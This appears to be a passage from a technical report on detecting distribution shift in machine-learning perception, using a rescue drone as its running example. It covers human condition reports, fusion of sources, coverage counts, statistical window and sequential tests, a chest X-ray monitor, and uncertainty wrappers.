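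The positions given in turbulence reports are often far off. Sharman (2023) states that half of the reports are wrong by more than 23 km. The NTSB cites a comparison with aircraft sensor data in which the average error was 22 to 28 miles (roughly 35 to 45 km). After an airliner hit turbulence over Nebraska in June 2015, the report was wrong by more than 140 miles, 1,000 feet of altitude and about 20 minutes. The captain had been flying the aircraft, requesting course changes and finding out how badly passengers were hurt. A rescuer on a riverbank won't be wrong by that much, but may also be too busy to note the time and place when conditions are worst.

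Pilots and ground staff also grade severity inconsistently. The pilot of a Boeing 757 reported airspeed changes from +20 to −40 knots in a mountain wave, a disturbance in the air flowing over mountains. That report was coded as a routine message with "light" turbulence. A report from an Airbus A380 of 10-knot airspeed changes and 1,000-foot altitude changes was coded as "urgent". The NTSB attributes such differences to a lack of criteria for reporting mountain waves. A drone team would have the same problem with "heavy snow" unless it defined the term, for example by whether a person can see the opposite bank.

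Accurate reports can also fail to reach the people who need them. Controllers near Nashville received 13 reports, mostly of icing, before and shortly after a fatal crash there in February 2014, but passed only one on to the national system. A forecaster who saw one report of moderate icing treated it as an isolated case, and the weather service issued no icing advisory for the area. Typing errors can have the same effect. A report of a funnel cloud never appeared on the main aviation weather website because of its formatting.

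Better forms would prevent some of these mistakes. Some phone and tablet apps already fill in the time and position. In a 2014 survey, pilots said they would be more likely to report if they could record these details with one button and choose the rest from menus. A drone team could use similar menus, with an "other" field for conditions such as smoke.

Pilots may also withhold reports to protect themselves. In the 2016 survey, 107 of 675 pilots worried that a report could lead to action against them, for example if they had flown into icing in an aircraft not approved for it. Similarly, a drone operator who reports heavy snow may be admitting that the flight is outside the ODD. Teams that punish operators for such reports will probably receive fewer of them.

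Training and direct requests seem to increase the number of reports. After a campaign in Alaska that included both, staff handled more than 3,000 pilot weather reports (PIREPs) in July 2016, 39% more than a year earlier. Radio contacts with pilots rose by 1.3% over the same period. The NTSB cautions that nobody knows how much of the increase in reports came from each measure or from the weather.

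### Attention, trust and response time

People who watch for rare events become less attentive over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed more jumps after the first half-hour. A drone operator who watches an empty river for hours may likewise miss the first ice.

Abraham and colleagues warn that supervisors who trust an autonomous system too much can lose track of the situation and then make poor decisions. They give no measurements, but in the 2021 experiment participants answered an average of 57% of the drone's questions, and some said the questions were hard to notice. Runs lasted at most 15 minutes and people had no other task, so the share could be lower on a long mission. A sound and a fixed place on the screen would make questions easier to notice.

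Participants trusted the drone more after it found the target quickly, although detection speed explained only about 15% of the variation in trust. Such trust can be misplaced when conditions change. After twenty successful flights in sunshine, an operator may trust the detector on the first snowy day, even though it has not been tested in snow on any of those flights. The software should therefore have the operator record what they see before it displays its own tag, so that they do not simply agree with it.

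Frequent warnings can also make people less responsive. In March 2012, a controller in Anchorage learned that a fighter pilot had encountered severe icing nearby, but did not tell the crew of an approaching Learjet. About 15 minutes later, ice covered the jet's windscreen, and it veered off the runway on landing. A representative of the US aviation regulator suggested that staff might have become complacent because they received so many icing reports.

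Operators sometimes have no time to answer a question. In the 2018 Uber crash, the car's system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact but did not determine that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before, and it was not designed to alert the operator. Even with an alert, the operator could hardly have read a question, looked up and answered it in 1.3 seconds. Questions about context suit conditions that last for minutes, and systems that can wait safely, such as a hovering drone.

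### When the operator sees only the video

A remote operator who watches only a drone's video relies on the same images as the detector. If water on the lens blurs them, the operator and the detector may both misidentify the blur as fog, a common-cause failure. The operator may still recognise smoke that a tagger would mislabel, but the software should treat the operator's answer as another reading of the same images, not as an independent observation.

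The 2021 experiment doesn't show how much such an operator would help. Participants could see the drone's video, but they also had seven cameras spread across the area. Some of the improvement in the capture rate must have come from those extra views.

In January 2026, a remote agent gave a Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer about a school bus, though no crash resulted. The car had stopped for the bus and sent the agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that the agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Waymo had already recalled its cars in December for passing school buses illegally. Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

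The agent was more than 1,800 km away and could see the bus only through cameras, so a poor view is one possible explanation. The question's wording may also have contributed, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking about these separately, with a "can't tell" option for each, would have made the answer clearer.

For the rescue drone, a second view could come from a person on the bank or a fixed camera on a bridge. Each report should record whether the operator saw the condition directly or on the drone's video, because the two kinds of report need separate error rates. A team can estimate these rates in training by having remote operators describe the river from the video while a colleague on the bank records the true conditions. Twenty answers per condition would give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of 11 percentage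 points if half of them were correct.

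## Comparing the live context with the training data

A weather report, a tag, a sensor reading and an operator's answer may conflict even when they describe the same moment, so the software first has to merge them into one estimate of the context. It can then calculate a shift score, which measures how poorly the training data cover that context.

### Combining the sources

Suppose the drone's software considers three kinds of weather. All the numbers in this example are invented. According to the weather service, clear weather is 60% likely, rain 30% and snow 10%. The tagger then labels the live video "snow", and the operator also reports snow.

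| | Clear | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the weather service | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the tagger outputs "snow" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Estimate after the tag | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Chance that the operator reports "snow" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Estimate after the operator's report | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

To include the tag, the software multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that tag in that weather. This gives 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for clear weather, 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 for rain and 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for snow. Dividing by their sum, 0.14, raises the probability of snow from 0.10 to 0.57. Repeating the step with the operator's report raises it to 0.95. If a source returns nothing, the software skips the step for that source.

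With t for the tag and o for the operator's report, the calculation is

P(c | t, o) ∝ P(c) · P(t | c) · P(o | c)

The formula assumes that, in any given weather, the tagger's errors are unrelated to the operator's. That is reasonable if the operator is standing on the riverbank. But if the operator is watching the drone's video, both rely on the same pixels, and a bank of white shingle that misleads the tagger may mislead the operator too. In that case 0.95 is too high, because the formula counts the same evidence twice.

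The correct formula replaces P(o | c) with P(o | c, t), the chance of the operator's report given both the weather and the tag. Suppose an operator watching the same video agrees with the tagger's "snow" output 40% of the time in clear weather, 50% in rain and 95% in snow. The probability of snow rises from 0.57 to only 0.74. The operator is no less accurate overall than before. In clear weather, the tagger outputs "snow" 5% of the time and the operator agrees with 40% of those tags, which accounts for all of the operator's 2% error rate.

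A team can measure this overlap by recording both answers on flights where someone on the bank notes the true weather. This takes many flights because only the cases where the tagger is wrong are useful. With a false-snow rate of 5%, the team needs about 2,000 clear-weather observations to collect 100 errors. Until then, it can use only the more accurate source. In this example, the operator's report alone gives a probability of 0.68.

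A snow forecast can also influence what the operator sees in a blurred picture, so the software should hide both the forecast and its own tag until the operator has answered.

The software then has to use these probabilities to judge how well the training data covers the current conditions. In the earlier training profile, 7,000 images show clear weather, 1,000 rain and 100 snow. If the team wants at least 500 images for the current condition, the corrected estimate gives a probability of 0.74 that there are fewer. This probability is a better measure of coverage than the weighted average of the counts, which is more than 1,000 even though snow, the most likely condition, has only 100 images.

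### Limits, counts and distances

Six kinds of comparison are in common use or follow directly from the training profile. They differ in how much live data they need.

| Comparison | Live input | What the team prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Declared limits | One context | A written range for each attribute |
| Coverage count | One context | The training profile |
| Quantile limits | One image | Statistics of the training images |
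| Distance | One image or context | Numerical features of the training data |
| Window test | A batch of images | A sample of training data |
| Sequential test | A stream of images | Scores for familiar images |

**Declared limits** are the simplest. If c_j is the live value of attribute j, and l_j and u_j are its limits, the software raises an alarm when

c_j < l_j or c_j > u_j for any j

A team can apply such limits to weather and position, or to properties of the picture such as brightness and contrast. Dario and colleagues describe earlier work on runway detection that projects an aircraft's position into the image, so a limit on the approach path becomes a limit on where and how the runway may appear. The weakness is that people may choose the limits without looking at the training data. The rescue drone is allowed to fly in light snow, so this check would pass a flight in light snow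 even if the training data contained no snow.

**Coverage counts** fill that gap. As *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes, a team can use the training set to estimate which inputs to expect and make that estimate part of the operational design domain. With n_c training images in context c, a simple shift score is

s(c) = 1 / (1 + n_c)

The score is 1 for an empty cell, about 0.01 for snow and 0.00014 for clear weather. The score uses the number of images instead of their share because a model can learn much more from 1% of a million images than from 1% of ten thousand. If many images come from the same few flights, n_c should be the number of flights.

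Counting has a problem at the boundaries between cells. If one cell ends at a visibility of 1,000 m, a live reading of 990 m gets no credit for training images taken at 1,010 m. A smoothed count avoids this by letting each training image contribute according to its distance from the live context:

n(c) = Σ_i exp(−d(c, c_i)² / 2)

Here c_i is the context of training image i, and d is the distance in units that the team chooses. With a unit of 200 m, a training image whose visibility differs from the live visibility by 20 m counts almost fully, and one that differs by 400 m counts as 0.14 of an image. The choice of unit affects the result, and the count still can't account for attributes that nobody recorded.

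**Quantile limits** on image statistics need no weather labels. Torens and colleagues use brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, and fit a beta distribution to each. Entropy measures how widely the pixel values are spread, and the beta distribution is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If F is the fitted cumulative distribution of a statistic x, the software can raise an alarm when

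x < F⁻¹(0.005) or x > F⁻¹(0.995)

so that about 1% of familiar images are outside the limits. For brightness that follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 8, the limits are about 0.2 and 0.8. Four statistics with independent errors would together flag about 4% of familiar images.

A single smooth curve fits some training sets badly. If half of the images show night scenes with brightness around 0.15 and half show day scenes around 0.6, a curve broad enough to cover both also covers dusk scenes around 0.35, which the training set may not contain. Different scenes can also have the same statistics; for example, snow at dusk may be as bright as grass at noon.

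**Distances** take account of how several measurements vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a live vector z from the training average μ is

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how strongly pairs of them move together. Suppose temperature and sun elevation have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, because most warm flights took place around midday. A flight with both values 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.6. If it is just as warm but the sun is 1.5 standard deviations below average, as on a summer evening, the distance is 4.7. Separate limits on the two attributes would treat these flights alike.

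This distance treats the training data as one cloud with its densest part in the middle, so it makes the same mistake about dusk as the single curve. A nearest-neighbour distance has no such assumption:

d(z) = min_i ‖z − z_i‖

The nearest-neighbour distance measures how far the live vector is from the closest training vector z_i. One stray snow image in the training data is therefore enough to make snow look familiar. Using the distance to the tenth-closest image instead helps, unless the ten closest images are all consecutive frames of the same video.

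Many systems calculate these distances from a neural network's internal features instead of weather attributes. Dario and colleagues point out that most such methods are for classifiers, which label a whole image, and very few are for object detectors like the drone's.

A third option is to compare whole images. *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) selects representative training images, called memories, and measures how far each live image is from the closest one. The distance is based on differences in brightness, contrast and structure between small patches. The software can display the closest memory and colour the pixels that differ most, which gives an engineer more information than the distance alone.

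### Testing a window of images

A window test collects many live images and checks whether their distribution matches that of the training data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time. It compares the cumulative distributions, which give the share of images at or below each value z, and takes the largest gap:

D = max_z |F_train(z) − F_live(z)|

If 50% of training images but 80% of live images have a brightness below 0.5, D is at least 0.30. For m independent live images and a much larger training sample, the threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of α is approximately

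θ = √(−ln(α/2) / (2m))

With 100 images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.16, so a gap of 0.30 would raise an alarm. With 1,000 images, the threshold falls to 0.05.

Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, apply this test to the confidence scores of image classifiers. They also show why scores for single images are not enough. When they gave five classifiers photographs of animals from unfamiliar classes, the distribution of scores differed from the usual one by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limits the detection rate of any rule based on a single score to at most 20 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. With batches of 1,000 images and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, their test detected the change every time.

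The number of images needed to detect a fault depends heavily on the fault and the classifier. For moderate blur, 30 to 300 images were enough, depending on the classifier. For slight sensor noise, even 10,000 were too few for any of the five classifiers. Noise that barely changes the scores may also barely affect accuracy, but noise that ruins accuracy does not necessarily lower the scores. When Sun and Lampert replaced every pixel with random black or white, the classifier with the lowest error rate on normal photographs labelled all the images "window screen", with higher average confidence than it had on normal photographs. Limits on entropy or edges would catch such images individually.

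The test is especially good at detecting a frozen camera. Thirty copies of the same image are enough, because their scores are identical, while those of thirty different images would vary.

To compare many measurements at once, a team can run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each and make every threshold stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. The alternative is a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which works with similarities between pairs of images:

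MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are training images, y and y′ are live images, and the function k is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for different ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.4 among training images, 0.9 among live images and 0.3 between the two groups. MMD² is then 0.4 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.7, whereas identical distributions would give about zero. To test whether a value could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles the labels "training" and "live" and recalculates MMD². The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

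Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection on Image Data in Manufacturing*, tried both tests on 6,131 photographs from a German carmaker's press shop. They simulated six camera faults, including blur, noise and wrong exposure, and paired each test with four ways of reducing an image to fewer numbers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected every fault in all four pairings, while MMD missed overexposure in one.

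They then reduced the number of test images and concluded that 600 were enough to detect all six faults. Overexposure was the hardest to detect, with a p-value of 0.55 at 500 images and 0.02 at 600. They report only one p-value per sample size, so the sudden drop may partly reflect which images were sampled. They also treat a p-value close to 1 as the best result when nothing has changed. In a well-calibrated test, however, p-values for unchanged data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.12 is no worse than 0.77.

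The tests reacted as strongly to a batch that contained only defective parts as to a new type of camera. A batch of defects changes the frequency of the labels while the camera stays the same. The p-value is the same in both cases, so someone still has to find the cause.

Window tests can also be slow. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023) note that the usual methods go through the whole training sample again for every window. Their alternative does most of the computation in advance. It sets ten thresholds on the model's confidence and calculates the smallest share of familiar images that should exceed each one. At runtime, the software only counts how many live images exceed each threshold and tests whether the shares are too low. They call this share "coverage", although it measures the model's confidence, not the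 amount of training data. They report detection at least as good as the best earlier methods, with about 100,000 times less computing time. A small drone would benefit from the saving, but the method depends on confidence, which can stay high when the model is wrong.

### Testing a stream

With a window of 600 images, the software has to collect all 600 before it can test for a shift. A sequential test updates its result after every image and can raise an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence of a shift.

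It starts by turning each image's shift score into a p-value. The team sets aside familiar images that it did not use to build the score, called the calibration set, and calculates

p = (number of calibration images with at least as high a score + 1) / (number of calibration images + 1)

If 9 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the live image, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. This is a conformal p-value, which is valid whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as familiar live images and calibration images are independent draws from the same source.

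A conformal martingale multiplies the evidence from successive images. One version starts at 1 and multiplies its current value M by 0.5/√p for each image:

M_new = M_old × 0.5 / √p

For familiar images, the factor averages exactly 1, so M does not grow on average. An image with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, and three in a row take it from 1 to 125. If the alarm is set to go off when M reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm on familiar, independent images is at most 1% for the whole flight, however long it lasts. A window test, by contrast, adds a new chance of a false alarm with every window.

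A long uneventful flight makes this test slow to react. Although the factor averages 1, it is usually below 1, so after 1,000 familiar images M is typically around e⁻¹⁹³. Bringing it back to 1 would take about 120 images with a p-value of 0.01. Developers can prevent this by resetting M to 1 whenever it falls lower, but they then lose the 1% guarantee for the whole flight.

Yang and colleagues describe a system by Cai and Koutsoukos that combines a martingale with a running sum of this kind. Its scores come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on the assumption that unfamiliar images are reconstructed less accurately. Yang and colleagues used simulated drives to compare that system with their memories. The training drives were in daytime with little rain, and the test consisted of 26 similar drives and 74 in heavy rain.

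| Method | False alarms | Missed heavy-rain drives | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest memory | 0 of 26 | 0 of 74 | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder of Cai and Koutsoukos | 2 of 26 | 0 of 74 | 56 ms |
| Another autoencoder method | 0 of 26 | 74 of 74 | 107 ms |

Heavy rain in a simulator is a large, uniform change, so the perfect score for memories may not carry over to a real river. Still, the result shows that a simple comparison with 141 stored images can match or beat a trained network.

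### Why a sunny flight can look like a shift

Suppose the drone's software records 50 weather readings during a flight, all clear. Of the 10,000 training images, 7,000 (70%) show clear weather. If the readings were independent draws from the training data, the probability of 50 clear readings would be 0.7⁵⁰, about 2 in 100 million. A test that compares whole distributions would therefore report a shift with great certainty, even though clear weather is the condition the training data covers best.

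Some developers want an alarm in such cases. Sun and Lampert describe a supermarket where customers suddenly buy only cheap products. They argue that a reliable test should report this change because it may mean that something has gone wrong, even though every product is familiar. That makes sense for a fixed camera that sees the full range of products every day, but a single flight never includes all the weather in the training set, so a missing condition is normal.

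The detector's expected error rate on a flight explains why coverage is the better test for one mission. If e(c) is its error rate in context c, then

error rate = Σ_c P_live(c) · e(c)

In unbroken sunshine, P_live is 1 for clear weather and 0 for everything else, so the error rate is e(clear). The absence of rain and snow cannot increase this rate, which depends on how well the detector learned clear weather. The available evidence of that is the number and variety of clear-weather images in the training data.

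The same asymmetry appears in the ratio

w(c) = P_live(c) / P_train(c)

For the sunny flight, the ratio for clear weather is 1/0.70, or about 1.4. For a flight entirely in snow, the ratio for snow is 1/0.01, or 100. A shift score based on the largest ratio therefore stays low in sunshine and rises in snow. Conditions that occur in training but not on the flight don't affect the score, because their ratio is zero.

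Comparing whole distributions becomes useful over a season. If snow flights rise from 1% to 20% of all missions, the team can no longer rely on the average accuracy it measured on the old mix. It may need more snow images even if no single flight was unexpected.

### Separating expected from unexplained change

A coverage check would pass the sunny flight even if a scratch on the lens had spoiled every picture. An ordinary window test could detect the scratch, but the sunshine would already have triggered an alarm. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) developed a test for this situation in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*.

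One example is a wildlife camera whose training images show different animals by day and by night. A batch of night images with only wolves and owls should not raise an alarm, because the camera normally records those animals at night. An owl in a daytime batch should raise one, even though the training set contains plenty of owls.

The test asks whether images from the same context still look the same. With X for the image and C for the context, it checks whether

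P_live(X | C = c) = P_train(X | C = c)

for the contexts that occur in the live data. The probabilities of the contexts themselves may change freely, so this test covers the kind of change that a coverage check misses.

The calculation has four steps:

1. The software sets aside some of the live contexts, for example a quarter of them.
2. For each one, it calculates an MMD in which only training and live images from similar contexts have much weight.
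3. It averages the results.
4. To find a p-value, it reassigns the labels "training" and "live" at random many times and recalculates the average.

Ordinary shuffling would not work in the last step because it would mix clear live images with snowy training images. Cobb and Van Looveren therefore train a small classifier to estimate how likely an image from each context is to be live, and reassign the labels with those probabilities, which preserves the relation between context and label.

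In simulations where only the mix of contexts changed, this context-aware test kept its false alarms at the intended rate, while standard tests raised far too many false alarms even when the range of contexts narrowed only slightly. In an experiment with photographs in six broad classes, the context-aware test also detected changes in one or two classes better than a standard MMD test, and did equally well when three or more changed.

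If a whole flight takes place in one context, such as clear weather, the team may only need to select the clear-weather training images and run an ordinary window test against those. Cobb and Van Looveren accept this simpler method for simple cases such as day and night, but found that it worked poorly when the context consisted of six numbers.

Neither method works in a context that is missing from the training data, because there is nothing to compare the live images with. The coverage check therefore has to come first. If it finds no training images of snow at night, the software should report the gap instead of running the test on the closest images.

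### Why video frames count for less than they seem to

Most of these tests assume independent images, but consecutive video frames are almost identical. Let r be the correlation between a measurement, such as brightness, in one frame and the next. If the correlation fades steadily with time, so that it is r² after two frames and r³ after three, then n frames carry about as much information about the average as

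n_eff = n (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent images. One minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames. With r = 0.99, this gives 1,800 × 0.01 / 1.99, or about 9 independent images.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold is about 0.04 for 1,800 independent images and about 0.5 for 9. Software that used 0.04 would raise an alarm on almost every flight, which would make the test useless. The threshold of 0.5 is only a rough guide, because the formula for n_eff strictly applies to averages.

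The result is also sensitive to r. When r is 0.95, the same minute is equivalent to 46 independent images, and when r is 0.999, it is equivalent to less than one. A team should estimate r from its own footage, separately for hovering and forward flight, because consecutive frames from a hovering drone are nearly the same.

One remedy is to sample frames less often. With r = 0.99, frames ten seconds apart have a correlation of about 0.05. But at six images a minute, collecting 600 images, as in the press-shop study, would take 100 minutes, which is longer than most small drones can fly. A window test is therefore better suited to a fixed camera or to data from many flights, while a coverage count can work from the first reading.

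Weather changes even more slowly than the image, so 50 readings from one sunny afternoon may amount to a single independent observation. The probability of seeing only sunny weather under the training distribution would then be 0.7, not 2 in 100 million, and correcting for the correlation would remove the false alarm on that flight. But readings from 50 sunny missions on widely separated days would be nearly independent, so a whole-distribution test would still report a shift, even though the training data covers sunny weather best.

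Yang and colleagues deal with related frames by changing how they combine the p-values. The usual approach, Fisher's method, multiplies them, which is valid only if they are independent. They use the harmonic mean instead:

p_window = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p_n)

If six nearly identical frames each have a p-value of 0.02, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of about 5 in a million because it treats the frames as independent. The harmonic mean of the p-values is still 0.02. The software compares this mean with a slightly adjusted threshold, which is meant to limit the false-alarm rate without assuming independence.

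That limit applies to each window, averaged over many drives. At 20 images per second, with a new window ending at each image, a limit of 1% still allows an average of up to 12 false alarms per minute. They would also tend to come in groups, since a drive in weather that is rare but present in the training data might raise one alarm after another, while most other drives raised none.

### A hospital example

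Hospitals face a similar problem when a scanner, its settings or the patients change. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for a model that detects ten kinds of findings in chest X-rays. Doctors rarely confirm the correct findings in time to measure the model's accuracy each day, so the monitor has to work without their confirmation.

The method combines scanner metadata, a short list of numbers that an autoencoder produces to summarize each image's appearance, and the model's output scores. The metadata, which hospitals store with each image in a format called DICOM, include the patient's age and sex, the direction of the view, the scanner's manufacturer and the exposure. They resemble the drone's context attributes because they describe the patient and how the hospital took the picture, without relying on the picture itself.

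Every day, the monitor compares the X-rays from the previous 30 days with a reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous values such as age and a chi-square test, which compares frequencies, for categories such as sex. Soin and colleagues found the p-values too noisy, so they use the size of each difference instead. The combined score is

S = Σ_i w_i (m_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where m_i is the result for feature i, and μ_i and σ_i are its average and standard deviation in the reference period. This puts all the features on a common scale. The weight w_i depends on how closely that feature followed the model's accuracy in earlier, labelled data. They set the signs so that a lower score means less agreement with the reference set.

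The researchers tested the monitor on X-rays that a Spanish hospital took in 2014, using its 2013 images as the reference. The model's performance did not visibly drop during 2014, so they simulated changes. In one test, a failed filter let side views through to a model trained only on frontal views. They measured the model's accuracy by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Model's AUROC | Combined score |
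|---|---|---|
| Frontal views only | Above 0.9 | Near its normal level |
| Frontal and side views | About 0.85 | About −4 |
| Side views only | About 0.75 | About −8 |

In another test, Soin and colleagues added X-rays of children, which had no metadata. The monitor still detected the change from the images and the model's scores. The monitor's score fell sharply when they added three children's images for each original one, while the model's accuracy for pneumonia fell less. They still consider the alarm appropriate because regulators do not usually clear such models for use on children.

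To lower the model's accuracy, the researchers selected X-rays with a disease that the model had scored low and X-rays without it that the model had scored high. Accuracy and the combined score both fell, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the selection directly changes the distribution of the model's scores, which are part of the monitor. The researchers had also added difficult cases of the same kind to the data they used to calculate the weights. The side views and children's X-rays are better evidence because the researchers selected them for reasons unrelated to the model's scores.

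The three sources also overlap. A side view changes the metadata, the appearance of the image and the model's output, so one cause is counted several times in the sum. This is harmless if the hospital uses the score only to rank days by how unusual they are. But a score of −8 does not mean eight standard deviations, and it can't validly be converted into a probability as if the sources were independent.

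The monitor can also raise an alarm when patients resemble those in the training set. If a hospital screened only young men for a month, the distributions of age and sex would change sharply, even if the training set contained thousands of young men. Soin and colleagues distinguish between a gradual change across all the images, which calls for a review of the model, and a single unusual X-ray, which calls for caution with that one result. Their monitor detects gradual changes. It skips any 30-day window with fewer than 150 examinations, so a hospital would need a separate check for a single unusual patient, such as the first child to be scanned.

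## Whether unfamiliar conditions predict errors

An object detector may still be correct when the shift score is high. The YOLO models, for example, worked well in fog even though their training data contained none. Detectors can also fail in weather that appears thousands of times in their training data. Dario and colleagues agree with Guérin and colleagues that unfamiliar input is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

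One way to judge an alarm is to compare it with rejecting images at random. If a vision model is wrong on 20% of images, about 20 of every 100 images rejected at random will be errors. An alarm that rejects 100 images and catches 20 errors is therefore no better than random rejection, even if it recognises unfamiliar weather well. Several research groups have tried to improve on random rejection by measuring how often a model fails in each condition.

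### Detection rates for each condition

A conditional detection rate is the share of real objects that a model finds in given conditions while its false-positive rate stays fixed. Abraham and colleagues base their version on work by McCurrie and colleagues (2020):

TPR(fpr | X) = F_M(F_N⁻¹(fpr | X) | X)

X is the context attributes, not the image. TPR is the detection rate, and fpr is the permitted false-positive rate. F_M is the cumulative distribution of scores for matches, such as real swimmers, and F_N is the cumulative distribution for non-matches, such as logs. The formula holds when low scores mean a match, as they do for a distance. If a detector gives swimmers high scores, the team can negate every score.

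For example, if scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and the non-matches are centred at 3, a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 3 − 2.33 = 0.67. If the matches are centred at 0 in clear weather, 75% of them fall below the threshold. If snow shifts their centre to 1.5, only 20% do.

Snow may change the logs' scores too. If it lowers the mean score of the non-matches from 3 to 2, the old threshold accepts 9% of them. Restoring the 1% rate requires lowering the threshold to −0.33, which cuts the detection rate to 3%. The team therefore has to measure both distributions in snow.

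Abraham and colleagues propose that the team tag the images with their attributes, calculate the similarity between every pair of images, and fit smooth curves that describe how the similarity scores depend on the attributes. To get a detection rate for swimmers, the team would need to replace these similarity scores with the detector's own scores for people and background.

Smooth curves can fill small gaps, for example by estimating the rate at a visibility of 500 m from images taken at 300 m and 800 m. They are much less reliable beyond the range of the data. The number of pairs can also give a false sense of precision, because 10,000 ordered pairs can come from only a hundred snow images.

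### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which sorts conditions into groups and gives an upper limit on the model's error rate in each. The wrapper is separate from the model and doesn't need access to its inner workings. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) gives a reason for this separation: information that shows an image is difficult often doesn't help the model find the right answer, so training tends to discard it.

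A team builds a wrapper in three steps:

1. It records the conditions of many images and whether the model was right, then fits a decision tree. The tree splits the images by questions such as "Is it raining?" until each final group, or leaf, has a fairly uniform error rate.
2. It runs new images, representative of real use, through the model and counts the errors in each leaf.
3. It turns each count into an upper bound on the error rate, at a chosen level of confidence.

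At runtime, the software finds the leaf that fits the current conditions and looks up its bound. A separate scope check estimates the probability that the model is outside its intended area of use, for example because GPS places a car outside Germany. If every out-of-scope answer counts as wrong, a leaf bound of u and an out-of-scope probability of s give a combined bound of 1 − (1 − u)(1 − s). With u at 5% and s at 2%, this is 6.9%.

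In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested wrappers on 1,307 series of real photographs, each showing a German traffic sign as a car approaches. They added nine artificial defects, including rain, haze, darkness, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. For the calibration and test images, they chose realistic combinations of defects using German weather records and street locations. Each leaf of a wrapper's decision tree contained at least 200 calibration images, and its bound on the error rate had a confidence level of 99.9%.

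The classifier was wrong on 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over all the images of a sign so far reduced this to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image. Groß and colleagues then built a wrapper that also used how well the classifier's successive predictions agreed. It could give an error bound of 0.72% for 65.9% of cases.

Most of this improvement came from the agreement between answers rather than from the weather. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), so lower is better. After majority voting, predicting the average error rate for every image would score 0.0526. The wrapper that used only the conditions of the current image scored 0.0498, about 5% better. Adding the agreement between answers lowered the score to 0.0356, 32% better than the constant prediction.

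Successive answers are not independent evidence, because haze that spoils one image usually spoils the next. When Groß and colleagues multiplied the error probabilities of successive images as if they were independent, the combined probability was far too low. Their experiment also doesn't test unfamiliar conditions, because all nine defects were present in the training images and the team left out the scope check.

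Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, found a much stronger link between conditions and errors when they ran a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, with weather drawn from ten years of observations. The decision tree scored 0.122, a 40% improvement over the 0.203 that would result from predicting the average error rate every time.

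But their attributes included the pedestrian's distance and how much of the pedestrian was hidden, which the simulator recorded exactly. A drone can't measure the distance to a swimmer it hasn't detected. Its weather attributes would also contain tagging errors, which would further weaken the link between unfamiliar conditions and errors.

A tree can also make the bound jump when conditions hardly change, for example when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 m to 15.1 m away. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods. The best, a random forest that averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score (0.119) than the single tree. However, all five underestimated the risk of error far more than the single tree did, which matters more in a safety check than a small gain in Brier score.

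### Why rare conditions stay uncertain

A wrapper needs test images from each condition, and rare conditions have few. If the detector makes no errors on n independent test images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Test images, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The rescue drone's profile contains five images of snow at night. Even if the team had kept all five out of training and the detector had got them all right, its error rate in those conditions could be as high as 45%, because a detector with that error rate still has a 5% chance of getting all five right. If the images all came from one flight, they might count as a single observation, and the error rate could be as high as 95%.

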